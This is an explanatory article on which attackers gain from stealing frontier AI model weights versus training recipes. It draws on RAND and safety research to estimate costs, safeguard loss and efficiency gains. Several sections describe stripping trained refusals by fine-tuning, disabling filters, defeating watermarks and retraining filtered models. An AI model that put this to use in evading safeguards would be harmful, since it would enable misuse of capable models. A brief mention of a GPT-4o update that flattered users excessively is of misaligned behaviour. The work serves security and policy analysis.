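# Which attackers gain from stolen AI model weights, and which from stolen training recipes

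## What does a thief hold after taking weights, and after taking a recipe?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, have two kinds of secret worth stealing. One is a model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the finished model. The other is its training recipe, the unpublished methods, code, settings and know-how used to build it. Two reports from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, set the terms people now use to discuss both. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the same framework to training recipes, using the slightly wider term "algorithmic insights".

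Whom a theft of weights or recipes endangers most depends on who the thief is, what they already own, and what they could have had without stealing. The common conclusion that stolen weights mainly endanger the public, since whoever holds them can misuse the model, while stolen recipes mainly endanger the developer's lead, may therefore not hold for every thief.

### How developers make a model, and what the file contains

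A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, and these numbers are the weights. During training, the developer feeds the network examples, usually text, measures how far its output is from the correct output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights encode what the model has learned.

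The work needs computing power, data and algorithms, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect and clean the data, then run it through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This second stage, called pre-training, produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers. It takes less computing power than pre-training but a great deal of labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model to get answers, called inference, is a separate expense that recurs with every use.

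Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, put a model of one trillion weights at 2 terabytes, at two bytes per weight, which would fit on a portable drive. RAND still says the size helps defenders, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a page of notes. But by 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

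Model weights are attractive to thieves because the developer has already paid for the training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of 2023. Reproducing such weights requires the chips, the data and the methods, while using a copy requires only the architecture (the structure of the network before training begins) and computing power for inference. RAND estimated that inference costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

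That inference price comes from 2024 and understates the cost of some newer uses, because many recent models work through long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing power. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. Serving as many users as a leading developer does could cost the thief far more than the training run would have. Running the model for one small team would cost much less.

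The stolen weights also don't include the product built around them. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some safeguards against harmful use, namely filters, user monitoring and account bans, are part of the product. The stolen copy lacks these but keeps the refusals trained into the model.

### What a recipe consists of

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Their definition excludes computing power, raw datasets, the weights themselves and anything already public. These insights fall into three kinds, according to the stage at which a developer uses them.

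- **Training.** A developer with a fixed budget of computing power has to choose between a bigger model and more data. Research on the best split, often known as the "Chinchilla" findings, moved common practice toward more data. Before publication, a result like that would have saved whoever held it a good deal of wasted computing.
- **Post-training.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This is a large part of what turned raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions.
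- **Inference and deployment.** In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which speeds up the output.

A thief generally either has a working copy of the weights or does not, but a recipe can be stolen in part. A full training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while some tricks fit into a few sentences. RAND's coding scheme for its expert workshop gives a 30-minute call as an example of how someone could pass on an insight. It also counts knowledge of what does not work, which may not be written down anywhere. A stolen recipe can therefore be anything from one overheard idea to the whole code repository with an engineer who can explain it.

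The 2026 report mainly contrasts the uses of stolen weights and stolen insights. Weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", so they can run the model, adapt it and extract value from it with no further research. An insight gives "the capacity to build frontier AI", and its holder can apply it to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with RLHF. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they were able to train from then on.

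How much a stolen recipe is worth depends on how far behind the thief was. The report cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years out of date needs about eight times as much computing power for the same result, and a complete stolen recipe would close that gap. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights keep their advantage for only weeks before other developers find them or something better replaces them, though others may last for years.

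They add that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, a condition that matters more here than the contrast. Others can still sell the recipe or use part of it to fill a particular gap.

The contrast fits training insights better than post-training and inference techniques, which often take few resources to apply. The same report warns that small teams or even individuals could use these techniques to strengthen base models that anyone can download. A thief with a stolen fine-tuning method and a free model is close to having a usable capability without training anything from scratch. Stolen weights, meanwhile, are not usable at once if the model is large and the thief lacks the hardware to run it.

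### What the weights give away about the recipe

Weights mostly do not expose the recipe, so stealing one is different from stealing the other. RAND's 2024 report says that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and a footnote in the 2026 report adds that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee's short and by its own account hasty essay on motives for theft, says that weights reveal the architecture but not much else.

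Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developers have published the weights, holds exactly what a weight thief would hold. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and about a week later the AI platform Hugging Face started a project to rebuild what was missing. Hugging Face's *Open-R1* lists the missing pieces as the training pipeline and the synthetic data, which together are most of what R1's developers had worked out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has the same gap. It gives the computing time for the larger of two open-weight models (2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip) but describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which is too little information to rebuild the model.

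Researchers have had some success working backwards from weights to training data, but only for the later stages of training. Morris and colleagues say these stages are easier to target because a model may lack the capacity to memorise everything it saw in pre-training, whereas a fine-tuning set (the examples for a later, smaller round of training) may take up less than a gigabyte. Their method compares a model before and after fine-tuning and searches public text for passages that would move the original model toward the fine-tuned one. A model trained on the passages they found sorted news stories by topic with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random passages and 88% for the real data.

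In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the share of the fine-tuning data that came from each category of text. Their best estimates missed the true shares by an average of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, both small language models. Guessing equal shares would have missed by 0.154 in both cases, so the GPT-2 result is a modest improvement on knowing nothing. Neither team tested its method on a model near the size of a frontier model. Both methods also need the base model as well as the finished one, so a thief who copied only the finished model could not use them.

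Stolen weights probably reveal the architecture and a usable part of the post-training data. The strongest evidence that they reveal more than the architecture is *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which found that open models readily repeat examples from their own post-training. A base model trained on the extracted examples recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. The paper studied only open models, but a thief with stolen weights can query the model just as freely. None of these methods is meant to recover the pre-training data, the code or the record of failed experiments.

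The assets overlap much more in two situations. In the first, which Banerjee raises, a developer might train a model on its own internal documents, and a thief could then get trade secrets by asking the stolen model for them. A reader replying to the essay doubted that current frontier models have such material in their training data, and Banerjee gives no example of this happening. In the second, the stolen model is good at AI research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times faster. A lagging country that stole it could use it for its own research. The weights would then supply some of the capacity to build that RAND associates with insights, even though they don't contain the recipe.

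Banerjee suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too. The two are still worth considering separately, because the same stolen material can be worth a lot to one thief and very little to another.

### Four attackers, two risks and one account of gain

Four kinds of attacker matter here.

- Criminals want money, and they usually prefer tools that work now.
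- Terrorist groups want to cause harm or fear, and few have technical staff or computing power to spare.
- Commercial competitors want customers and a better product. They may already own chips, data and research teams, and they have a legitimate business to lose.
- States want military, intelligence or economic advantage. Their means vary enormously, from countries with no large data centres to countries with AI industries of their own.

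RAND's five-step scale of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) places well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies on the same middle step, below the leading states. A gang and a rival company differ mostly in what they could do with the stolen material, rather than in their ability to steal it.

Stealing weights or recipes can raise two risks, and a single theft can raise both. Catastrophic-misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. Competitive risk is the risk that a developer or country loses its lead to a rival who did not pay for the research.

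To compare the attackers on equal terms, the sections that follow use a simple account. It is this reference's own device and not RAND's:

*gain = value with the stolen item − value of the best alternative − cost of using it − expected penalty*

The best alternative is whatever the attacker could get without the theft: a free open-weight model, a paid account, published research, or distillation (training one's own model on another's outputs). For a stolen model, the safety literature calls the difference between the first two terms uplift. The cost of use covers chips, staff and time. The expected penalty is the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss, and it depends on how openly the thief uses the stolen model or recipe. Banerjee notes that a developer could train a secret trigger phrase into a model, then type it into a suspect service to check whether the service is running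 a stolen copy.

This account leaves out the resources needed to carry out the theft, which depend on the defences. It also has no common measure of value, because a terrorist group values what everyone else counts as damage. We can therefore use it to rank the two thefts for one attacker, but not to rank attackers against each other.

A fraud gang can already write convincing messages with a free model, so it gains from stolen weights only if the stolen model can do something the free one cannot and the gang can afford to run it. A stolen recipe is worth little to the gang except for resale. A rival developer that already has a nearly equal model gains little from a copy it could not safely sell. But a stolen recipe could improve the rival's next model at small extra cost, and may leave no trace an outsider could detect.

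## What does it take to run stolen weights without safeguards?

RAND considers it "eminently feasible" for a thief who has the weights, the architecture and the computing power for inference to abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. It thinks the architecture is harder to protect than the weights, because it is much less information, which an engineer could memorize, and many more employees need to know it for their work.

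The last requirement is computing power. Someone running a stolen model has to pay for enough chips to hold the entire model, however little they use it. They cannot pay by the token, which would cost less than $7 for a million words at the price RAND gives of under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

### The hardware bill

Suppose the stolen model has one trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 terabyte in total. That is half the size given earlier for a model of this kind because it assumes the weights have been rounded, which developers often do to save memory, usually with a small loss of quality. To answer at a useful speed, the model has to fit into the memory of the GPUs, the specialised chips that do the calculations. A server with eight GPUs of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB, which would hold the weights but leave little space for the intermediate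 results of each request. Two such servers have 2,256 GB, which leaves more than half free for those results.

Assuming a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the sixteen GPUs cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. The year would cost about $280,000 at $2 an hour and about $840,000 at $6.

| Use of the stolen model | GPUs | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, one 40-hour week | 16 | $1,920 |
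| One trillion weights, 40 hours a week for a year | 16 | $100,000 |
| One trillion weights, a year without a break | 16 | $420,000 |
| Five trillion weights, a year without a break | 80 | $2.1 million |
| One hundred copies of the one-trillion model, a year without a break | 1,600 | $42 million |

Small users would pay far more per token than RAND's price. The two servers would have to produce 9.6 million tokens an hour to bring the cost down to half a cent per thousand. A team that used only 100,000 tokens an hour would pay 48 cents per thousand, nearly a hundred times as much, because the chips would be idle most of the time. Even so, a few weeks of use would cost less than many small businesses spend on rent.

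Renting suits a thief who wants the model for a short job, since the charges stop when the job ends. But the thief has to put the stolen file on someone else's machines and pay for them, which leaves a customer record and raises the chance of discovery. Buying servers keeps the file off other people's machines, but the thief has to pay for them upfront and then house, power and cool them. Someone who expected to run the servers continuously for three years would weigh the expense and work of owning them against about $1.26 million in rent. A company or government that already owns suitable chips pays only for electricity, though it gives up whatever else the chips could have been doing.

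GPUs process many requests together, so the tenth person using a pair of servers adds little to the cost. As more people join, answers eventually slow down, and the thief has to load another full copy of the weights onto another pair of servers. One person running hundreds of automated agents at once can also reach that point.

### The software and the people

Running stolen weights also takes engineering, which RAND's two requirements leave out. A model spread over sixteen GPUs needs serving software to divide the calculation among the chips, pass results between them and queue requests. Free packages do this for well-known open-weight models, but a secret model may have an architecture that none of them supports. The thief would then have to write the missing code or steal it too. The thief also needs the tokenizer, a small separate file that converts text into the numbers the model works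 with. An experienced team could probably manage all of this, but a gang in which no one has run a large model could be stuck for some time.

Running or retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that the risk from such models lies mostly with well-resourced actors. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in this barrier to use being high. But the framework also says that one professional team can lower the barrier for others by stripping a model's safeguards and releasing the result, which people without such skills can then download and run.

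If the same happened with stolen weights, one team's work would solve the engineering problem for everyone who received a copy. Each recipient would still need the chips, unless somebody offered the model as a service.

### The safeguards a thief leaves behind

Studies of open-weight models are the best guide to what happens to safeguards after a theft. The comparison is imperfect because the developer of an open-weight model chooses to publish it and can prepare for the release.

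Filters are usually separate programs that check a user's request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, so a thief who takes only the weights runs the model without them. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside open weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls them trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

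Monitoring fails because requests no longer pass through the developer's servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a recent case in which Anthropic discovered that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused the models, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because it runs Claude on a system it oversees. It could not have seen how people used a stolen copy on private hardware, and banning their accounts would not have stopped them from using it.

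The developer also can't recall stolen weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not recall. The developer of a stolen model is in the same position, and may not know about the theft. But the thief also misses out on the developer's later improvements.

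Developers can build a hidden signal into the weights that may let them recognise a copy even after someone has modified it. Tse and colleagues say that a determined user can defeat such signals with some effort, though the signals do make anonymous misuse harder. A signal might help to identify the thief, but it does not stop the model from answering requests.

Casper and colleagues write that closed frontier models are protected by a combination of training, filters and enforcement of usage rules. Theft removes the filters and the enforcement. The safeguards trained into the model may be weaker than those in a model meant for publication, because the developer designed the training to work alongside filters and enforcement.

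### Refusals, and OpenAI's attempt to remove them

Stolen weights retain the refusals trained into them, but further training can remove those refusals. Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, and that developers can at best make this burdensome. Many people have already removed refusals from open-weight models. CBS News found more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under a common search term for models without refusals, though several listings can be variants of one original model.

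Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which retraining a model on ordinary, harmless data weakened its safety training. A criminal who adapted a stolen model to a particular kind of fraud might therefore weaken its other refusals without trying. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with the model's size. If that holds at the frontier, removing safeguards would increase dangerous capability most in the most capable models.

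How much protection refusals give depends partly on which version of a model is stolen. A thief who takes a base model has no refusals to remove, because they are trained in later, during post-training. Developers may also keep finished models without refusals for internal testing, as OpenAI did with o3, one of its leading models of 2025.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of what a skilled adversary could do with a set of weights. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b before releasing it and compared the result with its version of o3 without refusals. The test assumed an adversary who had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. That description would also fit a well-funded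 weight thief.

The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Its scores rose on many biology tests. On OpenAI's own four tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

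The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error. In the more realistic simulated networks, neither the retrained model nor o3 completed any exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which practice at hacking did not fix.

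According to OpenAI's model card, its internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of the model. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and OpenAI was judging a model that it wanted to release.

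The result is somewhat reassuring about gpt-oss, but much less so about the theft of a stronger model. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to browse the web, so the adversary mainly released and sharpened abilities it already had. The capability a thief ends up with therefore depends heavily on how capable the model was when it was stolen. At the time of the study, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Someone who stole the model behind it would have started at a level that OpenAI's own specialists could not reach with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues still cite the 2025 study as their example of this kind of test, and a published equivalent for a 2026 model is hard to find.

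### Safeguards that might survive

Training a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Several research teams have instead tried to prevent the model from learning it, by removing the relevant text from the data before pre-training. If this works, a thief who removes the refusals still won't get that knowledge from the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on a full set of text and others on a filtered set. Their filter searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. In one version, a second program then read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest version removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, and filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models scored much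 lower on the target subjects, and in one test format they did no better than random guessing. The team saw no loss of ability elsewhere.

The team then attacked its own models by training them on the material it had filtered out. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of text. They resisted more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

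This is a real improvement, but O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not very much. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. A frontier model would cost far more to retrain, but anyone able to run one could probably afford it. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get. The dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset contained only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous information. If they are right, filtering works best against people who lack both the knowledge and the means to assemble such data, and a state with its own biologists would have little trouble doing so.

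Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant passage, and no defence the team tried worked against an attacker who both supplied the passage and retrained the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little if the person could have found and read the passage without it. That is a fair answer for simple facts, but less convincing for a model that can combine a hundred papers into a plan. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and small models with no chat training, so they cannot settle the matter.

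Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data may also work in much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It compared removing individual words and phrases with removing whole documents, and the effect of both methods grew with model size. With words and phrases removed, the largest model did no better on medical text than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth.

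The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned. Rathi and Radford separately tested how much training an attacker would need to restore the missing knowledge. Restoring medical knowledge in the largest filtered model took 13 times as much text as restoring it in a model that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a treatment meant to erase it. But as models grew larger, recovery took a smaller share of the original training with both methods, though that share fell more slowly with filtering.

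A newer method trains the model against the unwanted subject during pre-training. In *DETER* (2026), this made medical knowledge harder to restore, and it worked best when combined with filtering. The largest model tested had about one billion weights, and *DETER* does not claim that the result carries over to bigger models or to hazardous knowledge.

Results from released models are less encouraging than these experiments. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources in the training data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared it with a similar model trained on the full amount. Halving the text is much milder than removing it, so this is only weak evidence against thorough filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out certain viral genomes entirely. *The Effectiveness and Durability of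 Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it on the missing genomes, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as favourable where a developer can leave out a whole field of science or engineering, and unfavourable for narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as producing abusive text. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A developer that sells a coding assistant can hardly remove everything about software flaws, so a thief would probably find the model's hacking skills intact.

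A developer with paying customers in medicine and biology has good reason to keep a fully knowledgeable model for them. Some newer training methods can produce two versions of a model, one with a sensitive ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. Publishing only the limited version protects the public, but it does nothing against a thief who reaches the servers where the full version is stored. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an approach that could protect better against theft. The model itself lacks the sensitive knowledge, and trusted users get access to a separate database of sensitive material, which a thief would also have to steal.

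The remaining approach is to make the stolen file useless. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can unlock and run them. In *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), industry and government experts ranked secure hardware that protects models while they run fourth among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Those rankings show how much the experts want such protection, but Tse and colleagues report that no one has yet demonstrated this kind of encryption and key control on a frontier-size model.

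## What does it take to turn a stolen recipe into a capable model?

Whoever steals a recipe still has to build the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights "force multipliers" for computing power and data, and the arithmetic really is a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the usual formula in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Applied to a thief, it reads:

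*effective compute = efficiency multiplier × the thief's own compute*

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The multiplier is how many times more compute the thief would have needed to reach the same capability without the stolen recipe. If the recipe needs a third of the compute, the multiplier is three, and a thief with 1,000 GPUs can train a model that would otherwise have taken 3,000. A thief with no GPUs still can't train a model, however good the recipe is.

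The same recipe is therefore worth more to a thief who has more compute. If it makes compute ten times as effective, a thief with $1 million of compute gains the equivalent of another $9 million, and one with $1 billion gains the equivalent of another $9 billion.

### A billion-dollar run and a million-dollar gang

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a single run was about 5 × 10²⁶. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 350 million GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $1 billion. Finishing in three months would take about 160,000 GPUs.

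The assumed speed is close to what DeepSeek achieved with its reasoning model R1. Training R1 and its base model took about 2.9 million GPU-hours in total, based on the figure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and the base-model figure that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes from DeepSeek's earlier paper. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which comes to 3.8 × 10¹⁴ a second for each GPU. The assumed price may be slightly high. At the rents of $2.49 to $2.69 an hour that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives for Nvidia's H100 chip in late April 2026, the bill would fall to about $900 million.

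A recipe three times as efficient would cut the cost of the $1 billion run to about $350 million, and one ten times as efficient would cut it to about $100 million. With either recipe, a company that had planned to spend the billion would save most of it.

A gang with $1 million could rent about 330,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 150 GPUs for three months. That is a thousandth of what the training run needs, so the gang could complete it only with a recipe a thousand times as efficient as the one it replaced. With a recipe ten times as efficient, the money would cover 1% of the run. If the stolen recipe were ten times as efficient as the one behind R1, the gang could train roughly another R1, which anyone can already download for free. The same $1 million would pay to run a stolen model of one trillion weights for more than two years.

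### How big is the multiplier?

RAND's figure for algorithmic progress, a halving about every eight months of the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used a statistical model of more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Its estimate is equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall in the necessary compute each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The paper also found that growth in compute improved performance more than better methods did over the same period.

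Some newer estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper used models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. It estimated that the compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how it combined the lines. These estimates include gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues did not set out to measure.

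*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 out of individual inventions and got about 2.1-fold a year, which is at the low end of estimates. Epoch AI found published estimates for pre-training that ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's guess is 10-fold with post-training included, with an 80% probability that the figure is between 2 and 50. The disagreement has not narrowed much since, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that sources still differ by a factor of ten.

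The estimates imply very different gains for a thief. The table applies each estimated rate to a thief whose methods are six months behind the victim's, and to a gang that simply waits until $1 million of compute can do what $1 billion does today.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Multiplier for a thief six months behind | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.4 | 9.3 |
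| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10-fold | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, lower figure | 16-fold | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| MIRI, higher figure | 60-fold | 7.7 | 1.7 |

On the estimate by Ho and colleagues, a multiplier of three therefore corresponds to being about a year behind, and a multiplier of ten to a little over two years. On Epoch AI's estimate, the same multipliers correspond to about six months and to one year. No row in the table shows a multiplier close to a thousand for a thief who is six months behind.

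The last column shows how the rule weakens with time. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that if efficiency keeps improving, people will eventually be able to train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. The gang in the table can benefit from this without stealing anything if the methods become public, as they often do. *Are open models catching up*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, describes a repeating cycle in which one leading developer jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. But a model that costs $1 billion today will no longer be at the frontier by the time the gang can afford it.

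### Why small thieves may get a smaller multiplier

The table assumes that a better recipe helps everyone by the same factor, which Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They took a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute each weakened version needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

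Much larger savings came from replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and from the "Chinchilla" rebalancing of model size and data. The benefit of both changes grew with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of progress, with all changes included, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 100 at small compute budgets, but by a factor of about 3,360 at the budgets of 2023. They conclude that developers with a lot of compute have gained more from better algorithms than small developers have.

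The evidence for this is thin. The largest model in the study had 29 million weights, and the study extends the trend to runs many thousands of times bigger, a step Epoch AI describes as heroic. Both of the large changes are also public, and outsiders can't tell whether the methods developers keep secret today also save more in larger runs. If they do, a recipe that saves a factor of ten in a $1 billion run would save a smaller factor in a $1 million run, and the gang would be even further from a frontier model than the arithmetic suggests.

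The experiments also show that improvements overlap. Multiplying the separate savings from the tested changes would have given a factor of 21.7, but together the changes saved only a factor of 7.9. A thief who steals part of a recipe and already uses good methods therefore can't expect each stolen trick to help as much as it helped its inventor.

### Data, staff and failed runs

Under RAND's condition, the thief needs data and engineers as well as compute. The example so far includes only the compute cost of a run that works the first time.

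A stolen recipe comes without the training data, which may be much of what makes the recipe work. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data, though he says he is arguing from experience and offers no detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds the argument persuasive but doesn't think it explains all of the progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice tasks for their models.

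A thief could steal the training data too, but it is bulky. Ten trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, take up 40 terabytes before compression, twenty times as much as one trillion weights at two bytes each. Someone who takes only the recipe, perhaps because it is small enough to get out unnoticed, has to collect the data again and may need to pay to use a strong model to generate the synthetic part.

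Staff are expensive as well. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ten people at DeepSeek's rates would cost $1 million to $2 million a year, which would use up the gang's entire $1 million and leave nothing for renting GPUs.

Developers also use computing on runs that fail. Another analysis by Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million for the final run of V3, the model it later turned into R1, excludes earlier research and experiments. They cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, though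 that hardware also served users and trained other models.

This is where a complete recipe saves the most, because the victim has already paid for the experiments that led to it. How much of that cost a thief can avoid is uncertain. MiniMax and Z.ai can copy whatever other companies publish, yet they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying doesn't remove the need to experiment, and doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. But these companies have to guess at what their rivals keep secret, and a thief with the full code and records of failed experiments would have less to find out.

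The thief would still need some trial runs, because their chips, data and software differ from the victim's. Gundlach and colleagues found that even small models could be very sensitive to settings. With one common training method, they could hardly scale up a Transformer once they processed more than 128 examples at a time. DeepSeek tested its R1 methods on a 30-billion-weight model before using them on the full one. In a much smaller project, *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, took 1,697 GPU-hours in the runs that worked and 2,472 including failed attempts, or 46% more.

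If data, staff and trial runs together cost only as much as the final run, a thief with a tenfold better recipe would still need about $200 million to match the frontier run in the example. A large company or a government could afford that, but very few criminal or terrorist groups could.

### Improving a model that someone else has trained

A thief may not need to train a model from scratch, which is the strongest objection to the argument so far. RAND therefore warns about cheap post-training and inference methods, which also work on downloaded models.

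RAND gives the example of a thief with early knowledge of RLHF. Researchers described the method in 2017, when there was no capable language model to download, so a thief who had it earlier would have had to pre-train a model before getting much use out of it. Today, someone who stole an equally valuable post-training method could apply it to an open-weight model the same week. The best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

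The multiplier still applies here, but it now multiplies the compute used to train the downloaded model. That model's developer has already paid for this compute, so the thief pays only for the last stage of training.

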